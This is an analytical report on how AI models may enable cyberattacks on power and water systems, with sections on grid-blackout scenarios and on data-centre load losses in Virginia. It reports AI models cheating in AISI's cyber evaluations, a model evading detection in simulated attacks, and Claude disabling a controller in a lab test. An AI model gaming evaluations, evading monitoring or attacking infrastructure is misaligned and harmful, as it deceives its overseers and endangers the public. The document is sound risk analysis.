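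A simple model shows how performance could change so quickly. If the seven steps must be completed in order and each has the same probability p of success, the average number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p⁷, and the chance of completing all seven is p⁷.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 1.3 | 2% |
| 84% | 3.7 | 30% |

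The first row matches the average for the early 2026 models, and the second matches the completion rate for Mythos Preview. Raising the reliability of each step by about half makes a complete attack 15 times as likely. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these percentages are not measurements. The completion rate is also uncertain because 3 completions in only 10 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

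AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The tasks test general hacking skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, so the results are indirect evidence of models' ability to attack industrial systems.

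Judging by its post titles, AISI's blog had carried no newer Cooling Tower result by late October. In July, the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes in the simulation may have come from shortcuts that would not exist in a real plant.

More capable models have appeared since May. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI says the model can find unknown vulnerabilities in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a human directing each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, records a success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks and 52% in evading detection,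 with no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These results concern computer systems in general and don't measure what the model could do to an industrial plant.

### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and ban users. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy in private and remove its safeguards. The time it takes open-weight models to match closed ones therefore roughly measures how long defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates this gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so if the gap holds, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between August and November. However, AISI warned that its result does not predict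 whether open-weight models will match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the range once in ten attempts. It failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models succeeded in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

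The institutes did not report a test on the industrial range, so the assessment gives no direct evidence about power or water systems. It is still relevant to these systems because attackers often approach control systems through the office network, as the Monterrey intruder did. The institutes found that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended corporate network on its own, and this finding applies to many small utilities.

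### Written plans and a real controller

Frenos, which Proctor runs, tested planning rather than execution. It gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to plan how to achieve specific objectives. The tests included 2,520 attempts at complete attack plans. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, and the strongest American one scored 5.2%.

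Random variation is a minor problem. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, which puts the margin of error on a 90% score at about four percentage points. The definition of success is a bigger problem, because the models only had to write a plan, not carry it out. Frenos also did not name the models, so other researchers cannot check whether the low scores came from a lack of skill or from refusals to help. Frenos sells security testing for industrial systems, so it benefits from concern about their security. On the other hand, its co-founder Harry Thomas said that the software guiding the models was fairly simple and that better software could have raised their scores.

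Forescout, another security company, tested Claude on real hardware. Its researchers already had a working attack on one model of PLC, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. An earlier version of Claude only crashed the device. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a stronger version, Opus 4.6, produced a working attack after eight hours, with researchers steering it away from false leads. The last stage alone cost more than $500 in model fees. When Claude tried to extend the attack, it permanently disabled the controller. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* quotes Forescout's researchers as saying that cost, difficulty and the need for expertise probably make such attacks less attractive than easier alternatives for now.

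### From a test to a working plant

AISI's ranges start after the attacker has already entered the network. They contain a deliberate route to the target and have no staff who respond, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Each of these conditions makes an attack easier. If a real plant required 20 steps instead of seven, with the same 84% chance of success at each, the chance of completing the attack would fall from 30% to 3%. Detection would still be important, because an attacker who could make ten independent attempts unnoticed would have a chance of more than one in four of succeeding at least once. If staff had a 10% chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each step, they would stop about half of seven-step attacks and 88% of 20-step attacks.

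A written plan omits even more. It may rely on documentation that no longer matches the equipment, because engineers have often changed a plant over several decades. The plan is also untested until someone runs it, and the attacker may not be able to see how the machinery responds. Taking over a controller does not guarantee physical damage, because safety equipment may still contain the process and operators can run many plants by hand, as some American water utilities did in July.

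The tests omit some factors that could make real attacks more dangerous. A human attacker can help a model past a step where it gets stuck, as Forescout's researchers did. AISI expects scores would keep rising if models could use more than the 100 million tokens it allowed. Industrial equipment can also fail when it receives unexpected commands, so an unsuccessful attack may still interrupt a service. In Forescout's laboratory, Claude's attack went wrong but still disabled a controller, which would have caused an outage in a plant that depended on it.

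### Does AI replace rare expertise?

Help Net Security argues that attacks on machinery have remained rare because few attackers know how to break the machines. It compares two operations against Israel. In one, an intruder changed the settings of a food producer's refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending commands to the controller was easy, but choosing commands that would destroy the compressors required knowledge of refrigeration. In the other, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants deleted itself because of a programming error. The article identifies the Monterrey intrusion as the point where AI began to supply this knowledge, because Claude explained an industrial gateway to an intruder who had not known it was there.

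Other specialists agree that industrial systems are becoming easier to attack. According to CBINEWS, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said these systems were harder to attack when few people understood them. He thinks AI agents can now supply that knowledge on demand, including to groups one tier below the most capable states. Mueller said that attackers might previously have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before targeting it.

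This argument depends on treating several skills as one. Recognising an industrial gateway is much easier than knowing how to destroy a compressor, and the Monterrey incident shows only that a model can recognise a gateway. The failed malware is better evidence for the argument than Help Net Security suggests, because its developers left parts of the program unfinished and made a mistake in the rest, and models are good at fixing such problems. Both the Siemens advisory and Forescout's experiment involve AI helping to write attack software. A model may well have learned about physical processes from engineering textbooks, but none of these incidents shows an attacker using a model to choose settings that would wreck a machine.

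The opposite view is that much of this equipment was already easy to attack. An attack cut off the Danish utility's water service in 2024, when GPT-4o could complete fewer than two of the 32 steps in AISI's corporate range. Help Net Security reports that a group US agencies link to Iran has been accessing PLCs in government facilities, water systems and energy companies since at least March 2026 without needing to exploit a software flaw. Most victims of the summer water attacks were small community systems whose controllers were exposed to the internet and poorly protected. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, blamed 40 to 50 years of postponed maintenance. Security experts in CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* say that public water systems often lack defences.

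Poor protection explains the physical effects of attacks in 2026 better than AI does, but AI may still determine how many such attacks happen. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of capable groups multiplied by the number of sites each can attempt and the share of attempts that succeed. In a hypothetical case, ten groups each attempt five sites a month and one attempt in ten succeeds, which gives five successful attacks a month. If AI tripled the number of groups and let each attempt 20 sites, there would be 60 a month at the same success rate. Taking enough equipment off the internet to reduce that rate to one in a hundred would cut the number to six. The example shows why exposed equipment becomes more dangerous as AI lets more groups attack more sites, and why protecting it helps whether or not AI has much effect.

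The two views differ more about how severe the attacks will be. If AI mainly saves attackers time, the likely result is more incidents like those in Minnesota, which utilities can usually contain by switching to manual control. If models also supply knowledge of how the industrial process works, more attackers could destroy equipment that takes weeks or months to replace. The evidence that AI saves attackers time is already fairly strong, but the evidence that it supplies process knowledge comes from simulations and written plans. To cause damage on a national scale, attackers would also have to disable many well-defended sites at about the same time and stop operators from restoring them.

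## What a catastrophic attack on a power grid would require

A cyberattack on the US grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. This estimate comes from Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Such an outage would affect twice as many people as the 2003 North American blackout and last several times as long.

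Multiplying people by days gives 700 million person-days without power, at a cost of about $143 each. US economic output is roughly $250 per person per day, so the estimate equals a loss of a little over half of normal output in the blacked-out area. That is plausible, since many hospitals and data centres have generators, and people make up some of their lost work and shopping later.

GovAI considers two ways of causing such a blackout. In one, attackers physically damage critical equipment that takes a long time to repair. In the other, they trigger a cascading failure and then keep the power off. They would have to keep it off because operators can restore power within about a day of a cascade, as they did in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

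Neither route depends on a single rare technical skill. The main limit appears to be the capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. This matters for AI policy because developers can test a model for one dangerous skill much more easily than for the ability to run a large operation. Computer worms are different because they copy themselves from machine to machine, so attackers do not have to run a separate operation against each victim. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), John Halstead and Luca Righetti find that the capability bottleneck for worms is relatively narrow. They estimate that the NotPetya worm of 2017 caused about $10 billion of damage and that a worst-case version could have caused around $100 billion.

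### What attacks on grids have achieved

The largest blackout that a cyberattack is known to have caused was in Ukraine in 2015. According to *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025), it cut power to 230,000 people for between one and six hours. If everyone had been without power for the full six hours, the total would be 57,500 person-days. GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times larger, consistent with its stated gap of four orders of magnitude. If everyone had got power back after an hour, the scenario would be about 73,000 times larger.

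| Event | People without power | Duration | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, 2015 | 230,000 | 1 to 6 hours | 10,000 to 57,500 |
| Cyberattack in Kyiv, 2016 | Part of the city | About an hour | Under 42,000, even if a million people lost power |
| Cyberattack in Poland, December 2025 | None | None | 0 |
| Accidental North American blackout, 2003 | 50 million | About 29 hours | 60 million |
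| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 7 days | 700 million |

The Polish attack is the most informative about coordination. According to Centrii's *New Modeling Shows 92% Probability of a Major Attack on Texas Battery* (2026), the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and disrupted the farms' communications with local network operators, but the farms kept generating. That many sites falls within GovAI's "dozens". The attackers reached all of them in one operation without cutting off any customers, so the number of targets is a poor measure of an attack unless the grid cannot run without those targets.

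A failed attack on Ukraine in April 2022 would have been much larger. Johansmeyer reports that it could have cut power to 2 million people and that its malware was meant to hinder restoration. If all of them had lost power for a week, the outage would have totaled 14 million person-days, or 2% of GovAI's scenario. That November, Russian missiles and bombs left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power.

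Johansmeyer, who spent much of his career in insurance, concludes that a cyberattack is highly unlikely to black out tens of millions of people. He notes that victims can usually reverse the damage from cyberattacks quickly, and that only eight of 873 state-linked operations recorded between 2005 and 2023 involved sabotage or data destruction at energy facilities. Most of those operations are weak evidence of how hard it is to cause a blackout, because spies generally want to stay hidden and have no reason to cause one. Ukraine is better evidence, because Russia was at war, had an obvious motive and had years of practice on the same grid, yet still did more damage to it with missiles than with cyberattacks. None of this shows what attackers could do with the AI models of late 2026.

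### Lloyd's and the cost of a longer blackout

At its upper end, the best-known earlier estimate is more than ten times GovAI's. *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), a report by the London insurance market and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical attack in which malware damages 50 large generators in the north-eastern United States, about 7% of those in the region. The grid collapses and 93 million people lose power. Operators reconnect half the region within three days, but some places wait two weeks, partly because utilities hesitate to restart equipment before they know what went wrong. Two more severe versions have longer outages, and in one of them the malware damages 100 generators.

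| Version of Lloyd's scenario | Average outage per person | Direct losses | Direct losses per person-day | Lost output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 3.78 days | $60.9 billion | $173 | $243 billion |
| Middle | 8.08 days | $130.2 billion | $173 | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 13.83 days | $222.8 billion | $173 | $1,024 billion |

Direct losses are proportional to person-days, at a rate of $173 each in 2015 dollars. This is close to GovAI's $143, although it would be higher in today's dollars. The five-year figures come from a separate calculation. The Cambridge team assumed that consumption and labour productivity would fall by half for the length of the outage in the affected region, which holds 29.5% of the US population. In the mildest version, that is 0.295 × 3.78 ÷ 91 × 0.5, or 0.61% of a quarter's national total. They added a complete stop to the region's exports and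 a fall in confidence of 5%, 10% or 20%, then ran these shocks through a model of the whole economy.

Johansmeyer objects that the 2003 blackout cost under $10 billion, so doubling the number of people affected should not multiply the cost by 24. But his comparison ignores how long the outages last, and it sets the immediate cost of the 2003 blackout against five years of lost output. The mildest version of Lloyd's scenario has about six times the person-days without power and about six times the direct cost of the 2003 blackout, as one would expect. Johansmeyer's objection does apply to the five-year totals, which depend heavily on an assumed loss of confidence that past blackouts do little to support.

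The choice between the two kinds of cost also changes how hard the attack looks. At Lloyd's five-year rate of about $690 per person-day, a blackout affecting 100 million people would need to last only a day and a half to cost $100 billion. GovAI's figure of a week therefore depends on counting mostly immediate losses, which seems the safer choice given how fast people recovered from the blackouts of 2003 and 2025.

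Neither estimate includes a monetary value for deaths. Hurricane Ida in 2021 gives a rough sense of how many people might die. Over a million Louisiana households had no power for more than a week in extreme heat, and more than 80 people died. The same death rate among 100 million people would be about 3,000 deaths. The storm itself killed some of Ida's victims, which makes that figure too high, but help from states that still had power probably kept Louisiana's death toll down.

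Lloyd's described its scenario as an improbable stress test, but judged the event likely enough to fall within the 1-in-200-year standard for events that insurers must be able to survive. The scenario was meant to show which insurance policies would have to pay out, and a severe but coherent scenario is more useful for that than a likely one.

### The estimate for Texas batteries

Centrii, which sells cyber-risk software to energy companies, published a more alarming estimate in September 2026. Grid batteries charge and discharge to keep supply and demand in balance, and Centrii modelled an attacker taking over about 5% of the ones in Texas. It estimated that the attack would cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage and could affect 30 million people. It also estimated a 92% probability of a major attack on battery storage by 2031 under average security practices, or 61% with strict certification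 and regular drills.

According to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, the 92% is the probability of at least one attack that affects a million people or more over five years, while the $65 billion is the cost of a different event, a blackout across Texas. A 92% probability over five years is equivalent to about 40% a year, for something that has never happened. The simulation ran 10,000 times, but each run used assumed rates of successful intrusion and an assumed 15% annual improvement in attackers' abilities, so repeating it cannot make the result more accurate than those assumptions.

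Other numbers are also hard to reconcile. Help Net Security notes that two of Centrii's figures for how many batteries an attacker would need differ by two orders of magnitude, possibly because one describes a regional test network. The model gives Texas about 28 gigawatts of batteries, but *Understanding Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), a presentation from the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, put the installed total at 15.7 gigawatts in February. Developers planned to add 12.9 gigawatts during 2026, so the model seems to assume that they finish everything by the end of the year. A parallel estimate for Great Britain has 67 million people losing power at a cost of £2 billion to £10 billion, about a tenth as much per person as in Texas. At GovAI's $143 a day, the Texas range corresponds to a blackout of between three days and two weeks, but Centrii's announcement of the results gives no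 duration.

The model is still a good reason to ask how many targets a modern grid presents. In a study for Johns Hopkins APL, Stockton argues that spreading generation and batteries over many sites protects the grid, because attackers would have to disrupt far more of them. Centrii's chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, replies in effect that a few cloud platforms control many of those sites. Both can be right, because a thousand separately controlled batteries may become closer to one target if a single company dispatches them all. Such shared control is the most serious challenge to GovAI's view that coordination is the main limit, whether or not Centrii's probabilities are right.

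### Could AI agents do the coordinating?

A large attack takes a lot of skilled labour. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a team with a broad set of skills that is willing to spend many months on planning. If each target took three months of an expert's time, a hundred targets would take 25 expert-years, which few organisations could supply in secret. If AI agents did 90% of the work, the same operation would take 2.5 expert-years.

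In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, argues that three things have kept cyberattacks from having broad and lasting effects: attackers could not predict results with confidence, secrecy rules got in their way, and they had too few experts. He thinks AI will mainly relieve the shortage of experts, which he considers the most important of the three. Some evidence already supports this. According to ThreatBeat, Anthropic assessed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty targets and automated 80–90% of the operation.

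That campaign is only partial evidence about a grid attack. Spies can work through thirty targets one at a time and keep whatever they get, while an attacker who wants a blackout needs many intrusions to stay hidden until a chosen moment and then work together. More labour does not keep those intrusions hidden. If defenders have a 2% chance of discovering the intrusion at each of 100 sites, the chance that they discover none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. At 200 sites it is under 2%. One discovery may not end the operation, particularly if utilities fail to warn one another, but it gives other utilities something to look for. An AI agent would have to be harder to detect than human attackers, as well as faster. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) says that new tests should include active defenders, which would help to measure how well agents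 avoid detection.

Attackers also cannot rehearse on a working grid, so even AI agents that understood each device could misjudge how the whole network would respond. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI makes attacks more efficient but not more effective, and that defenders have more to gain from automation. The claim about defenders seems too optimistic for small utilities with nobody to run defensive tools.

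AI agents will probably loosen the limit GovAI identified, and the shortage of experts is likely to ease first. Detection and unpredictable effects would then become the main obstacles. GovAI's finding describes the situation in mid-2026, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for long.

### Fear of retaliation

GovAI notes that the most capable states may already be able to carry out an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. Outside a war, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back, so it is unclear whether better AI would raise the risk from them by much. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, likewise says in Axios' *The Big One* that the United States would respond, and not necessarily only in cyberspace.

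Deterrence is weaker in wartime, when an attacker has less retaliation left to fear and may gain more from a blackout. Chinese operatives have already gained access to parts of the US grid to prepare for disruption during a possible conflict, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. Nakasone worries that a state could break into a critical system, lose control of an AI agent there and cause an unintended outage.

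Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. In the Lloyd's scenario nobody ever identifies the attackers, and Narezzi told Help Net Security that investigators might never confirm that an attack on batteries was deliberate. He may be right about a small incident. But a state planning to attack a hundred sites could not count on staying anonymous, because the attack would leave evidence at many of them and governments can act on intelligence that would not convince a court.

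*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorists may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. They have little or no territory or economy to lose. Criminals are also hard to retaliate against, but they want money, and a national blackout would bring them little of it and a lot of attention from the police and the military.

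The number of capable non-state groups may matter more than the number of capable states. Suppose five states could carry out the attack and each had a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 0.5%. If AI gave the same ability to 20 non-state groups, each with a 2% chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt by those groups would be about 33%. These inputs are invented, but they show why deterring states would leave most of the risk in place if the ability spreads.

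GovAI replies that an AI system able to give low-skilled groups this ability would probably pose more serious risks in other fields too, so developers would need strong safeguards even before grid attacks became a concern. This is persuasive about low-skilled groups, but less so about moderately skilled ones, such as weaker states and the hackers they sponsor, which might need only modest help.

### Would $10 billion be a better threshold?

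GovAI therefore concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it, and that attacks costing around $10 billion, which it considers qualitatively easier, may provide more useful capability thresholds. The arithmetic supports this, since at $143 per person-day, $10 billion is 70 million person-days, only slightly more than the 2003 blackout. An attacker would need to set off one very large cascade but would not have to stop operators from restoring power for a week, which is perhaps the hardest part of the larger attack. The smaller attack would still be difficult, because 70 million person-days is about 1,200 times the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

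The smaller attack also deserves more attention if it is more than ten times as likely as the larger one, because its expected cost is then higher. Nobody has reliable estimates of either probability, but a $10 billion attack would require fewer sites, less time and a smaller team. One worm and one accidental blackout have already caused losses close to that amount.

A threshold in dollars is hard to apply because no test of a model produces a result in dollars. OpenAI defines its "High" and "Critical" cyber levels by what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to connect such levels to financial losses, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It measures ability with AISI's simulated corporate network, which contains no power equipment, and acknowledges that the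 link between ability and losses rests on assumptions. A more direct threshold would be the number of defended industrial sites that a model can help a small team attack at once without detection, since that is close to the limit GovAI found.

Even the proposed $10 billion threshold may be too high to include the attacks states are most willing to make. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a state that wants to inflict billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain, and therefore cuts off power to only about 1 million customers. A customer is usually a household or business, so this might be 2.5 million people. A week without power would cost them about $2.5 billion at GovAI's rate, a quarter of the threshold.

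## How AI data centres can destabilise a power grid

Data centres can disturb a grid without any attacker, because their protective equipment reacts to the same fault at almost the same moment. On 22 July 2026, a fault on one power line in Northern Virginia led data centres to drop about 3,800 MW of demand, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. It was the largest event of this kind yet on PJM's grid, which is the largest in the US and serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. The grid recovered within minutes.

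The published findings do not distinguish AI servers from other computing, but both affect the grid in the same way when they disconnect. AI increases this hazard by adding many more data centres, often close together. Training AI models also creates a different hazard, because a single site's power demand can change sharply from one second to the next.

### From a line fault to a loss of demand

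A short circuit on a power line pulls down the voltage in the surrounding area until relays disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Many faults clear by themselves, so automatic equipment then reconnects the line, which is called reclosing. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips and the relays disconnect the line again. Utilities often allow several reclosing attempts.

Even a short dip can crash a server, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies that take over instantly. How long the grid then goes without that demand depends on the equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada, found three common patterns in NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*:

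- Battery systems usually return the servers to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers.
- Rotary systems run a generator from a flywheel while a diesel engine starts. Staff typically have to reconnect the building to the grid by hand.
- Some data centres count voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute move the building to backup power, and it stays there until staff reconnect it.

All of these protect the building, but the counters interact badly with reclosing, because repeated attempts to restore a damaged line produce the series of dips that triggers them.

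Once the demand has gone, the grid frequency rises. Voltage rises too, as it did on Spain's lightly loaded lines in April 2025. Utilities use capacitor banks to hold voltage up when demand is high, and these add to the voltage rise until relays or operators switch them off.

Reconnection can cause a second shock in the opposite direction. If 3,800 MW returned at once, the frequency would fall by about as much as it had risen, and generators that had just cut their output would have to raise it again. Spread evenly over 30 minutes, the same demand would return at about 127 MW a minute, which generators can follow much more easily. NERC warns that uncontrolled reconnection could cause problems, though it found no significant ones in the 2024 event it reviewed.

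### The events of July 2024 and July 2026

The 2024 event began at about 19:00 on 10 July, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's reclosing equipment made three attempts at each end, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each fault correctly in 42 to 66 milliseconds, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Demand from data centres fell by about 1,500 MW. About 1,260 MW of that was lost at the third dip and did not return for hours. NERC found that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected all of the lost load.

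Badly tightened bolts apparently caused the larger event two years later, according to preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). A connection on another 230-kilovolt line overheated, and at 07:56 one of a pair of conductors pulled out of its sleeve. The relays again worked as designed, and the reclosing equipment again tried to restore a line that was still damaged. Dominion Energy, the local utility, recorded the loss of 2,970 MW at 07:56:33, 24 seconds after the line first opened and after several failed attempts to restore it. That timing is consistent with a role for the counters NERC found in 2024, but the preliminary findings do not identify them as the cause.

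The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to switch to backup power, removing another 1,099 MW. This second wave is the most worrying part of the event because it was triggered by the first data centres disconnecting, and only indirectly by the original fault.

Published figures for the total drop in demand differ mainly because they measure different things. The first wave was about 3,000 MW, close to early estimates from Ting Labs, a company with 1.4 million electrical sensors in homes, and from McLaughlin (2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). PJM saw total demand fall from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW. Dominion's own area lost 3,869 MW between two readings a minute apart. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than either measured drop, perhaps because some buildings had returned to the grid before others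 left. PJM's data show the whole drop by 07:56:45, almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave, so one set of timestamps is probably late. PJM and Dominion both use about 3,800 MW as the total.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Time for the frequency to recover | About 4 minutes | About 10 minutes |
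| Return of the demand | Most of it after hours | Within 30 minutes |

Within half a minute of the 2026 fault, PJM's exports to neighbouring grids had risen by about 3,200 MW, so the rest of eastern North America absorbed much of the surplus. NERC's rules allowed PJM 30 minutes to bring its own imbalance back within the permitted range, and it took nine. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically, nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and two shunt reactors came on about three minutes after the fault. McLaughlin wrote that residents of Northern Virginia reported flickering lights and odd noises from air conditioners and refrigerators. Ting Labs found that the strongest effects lasted about two minutes and that the large voltage swings stayed mostly in Virginia and Maryland.

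### How far the frequency moves

Two formulas describe how the frequency responds to a sudden loss of demand:

Initial rate of change = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

Settled change = ΔP ÷ β

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the demand lost, S is the total rating of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds they could supply full output from the energy stored in their rotation. β is the frequency response, or how many megawatts generators and customers automatically adjust by for each hertz of change. The first formula applies to the moments before turbine controls act. The second gives the new frequency after they have acted but before operators restore the balance.

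H and S change from hour to hour. Suppose, in round numbers, that the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that covers most of eastern North America, had 500,000 MW of generators running with an average H of 4 seconds. The first wave of 2,970 MW would then have raised the frequency at 60 × 2,970 ÷ (2 × 4 × 500,000), or about 0.045 Hz per second. At that rate, the frequency would rise 0.09 Hz in two seconds.

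For β, NERC's *OY 2025 Frequency Bias Annual Calculations* (2025) gives two published values. Grid operators in the Eastern Interconnection use control settings that add up to 4,714 MW per 0.1 Hz, or about 47,100 MW per hertz. The minimum response they must provide together is much lower, at 923 MW per 0.1 Hz. For a loss of 3,800 MW, the formula gives:

- 3,800 ÷ 47,100 = 0.08 Hz with the control settings
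- 3,800 ÷ 9,230 = 0.41 Hz with the minimum response

The actual peak was 0.092 Hz above normal, close to the value calculated from the control settings. This check is rough, because the formula gives the settled frequency, not the peak, and the control settings are not measurements of how generators respond. It still suggests that the grid had several times the required response that morning.

A loss of demand would have to be much larger to be dangerous. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) sets out PJM's draft rules for data centres, which treat anything up to 61.2 Hz as a range for continuous operation. Reaching that limit would take a loss of about 57,000 MW with the control settings, or 11,000 MW with the minimum response. Some generators could disconnect at a lower frequency, and the response is weaker when many generators are already at their lowest output. NERC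 also calculates the minimum response to protect the grid against a loss of generation, not a loss of demand. Even so, Northern Virginia's data centres alone probably could not bring the Eastern Interconnection as a whole close to the frequency limit. Texas has a separate and much smaller grid, where the same loss would raise the frequency more.

### Why local voltage is the tighter limit

The whole interconnection shares one frequency, but voltage depends on nearby lines and equipment. Dominion has two main clusters of data centres in Northern Virginia, with maximum demands of 4,248 MW and 2,186 MW. If both disconnected at once, the frequency would rise by only about 0.14 Hz given the control settings, but the lines around the clusters would lose most of the load they were built to carry.

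The 2024 event shows that voltage has much less room to rise than frequency. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, which is about 70% of the 10% margin within which PJM's draft rules count voltage as recovered. The change in frequency was about 4% of its 1.2 Hz margin. NERC judged that the voltage posed no reliability risk, but operators still had to lower it.

In 2026 the voltage rose far enough to cause further disconnections. The second wave was 37% as large as the first. In the branching model, that would be a λ of about 0.37, measured in megawatts instead of failed components. A cascade with that ratio dies out quickly. The ratio could be higher in a denser cluster, or in one where more equipment has the same settings. High voltage can also trip generators, as it did in Spain, and the grid would then lose supply as well as demand.

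No fixed number of megawatts therefore separates a safe loss of load from a dangerous one. In Northern Virginia, losing about 3,000 MW started a short cascade but did not cause a blackout. Ting Labs notes that after the earlier, smaller events, a senior PJM executive had publicly asked what a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 MW might do. The effect of losing 5,000 MW depends on where the data centres are, how many capacitor banks are connected and how quickly equipment can absorb the extra reactive power.

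### Rapid swings in AI workloads

Training a large AI model can disturb the grid even when no power line has failed. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. The International Energy Agency reports that an AI data centre's demand can change by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, which is more than 500 MW for a 1,000 MW site.

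A single 500 MW change in demand has little effect on a large grid. In the Eastern Interconnection, it would shift the settled frequency by about 0.01 Hz. Repeated changes are more dangerous because generators in different parts of a grid can swing against one another like weights joined by springs, typically once every one to ten seconds across long distances. If a data centre's demand rises and falls at the same rate, the swings grow.

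In the simplest model of such an oscillation, a power swing at the grid's natural frequency causes a response 1 ÷ (2ζ) times as large as a slow change of the same size would, where ζ, the damping ratio, measures how quickly an oscillation dies away by itself. The response is ten times as large at a damping ratio of 5% and 25 times as large at 2%. A moderate swing at the natural frequency can therefore do more harm than a larger one at another frequency, and a change to the training software could alter the frequency of the swings without any change to the data centre's electrical equipment.

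The measures needed to stop oscillations can also contribute to a blackout, as happened in Spain in April 2025. Data centres had no reported part in those oscillations.

The evidence for this hazard is weaker than for sudden disconnection. Both Virginia events followed line faults, so they provide little evidence about training workloads. Grid operators also know less about what to expect from each site, and NERC recommends that planners collect data on how fast a data centre's demand can change and how much of its work is AI training.

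Companies can reduce these swings in demand by staggering the work or by giving idle chips meaningless calculations to do, which wastes electricity. They can also install batteries. Suppose that a site's demand alternates every second between 500 and 1,000 MW. To keep the site's draw from the grid at 750 MW, a battery would have to supply or absorb 250 MW for one second at a time. That is only about 70 kilowatt-hours, as much as an electric car's battery holds, but no car battery can deliver it in a second, so the cost comes from equipment that can handle that much power.

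Batteries that are not already full could also reduce the effect of a sudden disconnection by charging from the grid when the servers stop drawing power. To absorb 3,800 MW for the nine minutes that PJM needed in July, the batteries would have needed about 570 MWh of free capacity.

### The new rules

NERC issued its highest level of alert on data centres on 4 May 2026. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) reported that responses to a milder alert in 2025 had shown that many grid companies had no specific procedures for modelling, testing or operating large computing sites. The draft in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) recommends seven actions for grid companies, including studying every year how much computing load an area can safely take, installing fault recorders, and testing new sites by changing the voltage by at least 10% while the computers are running. Grid companies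 had to report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

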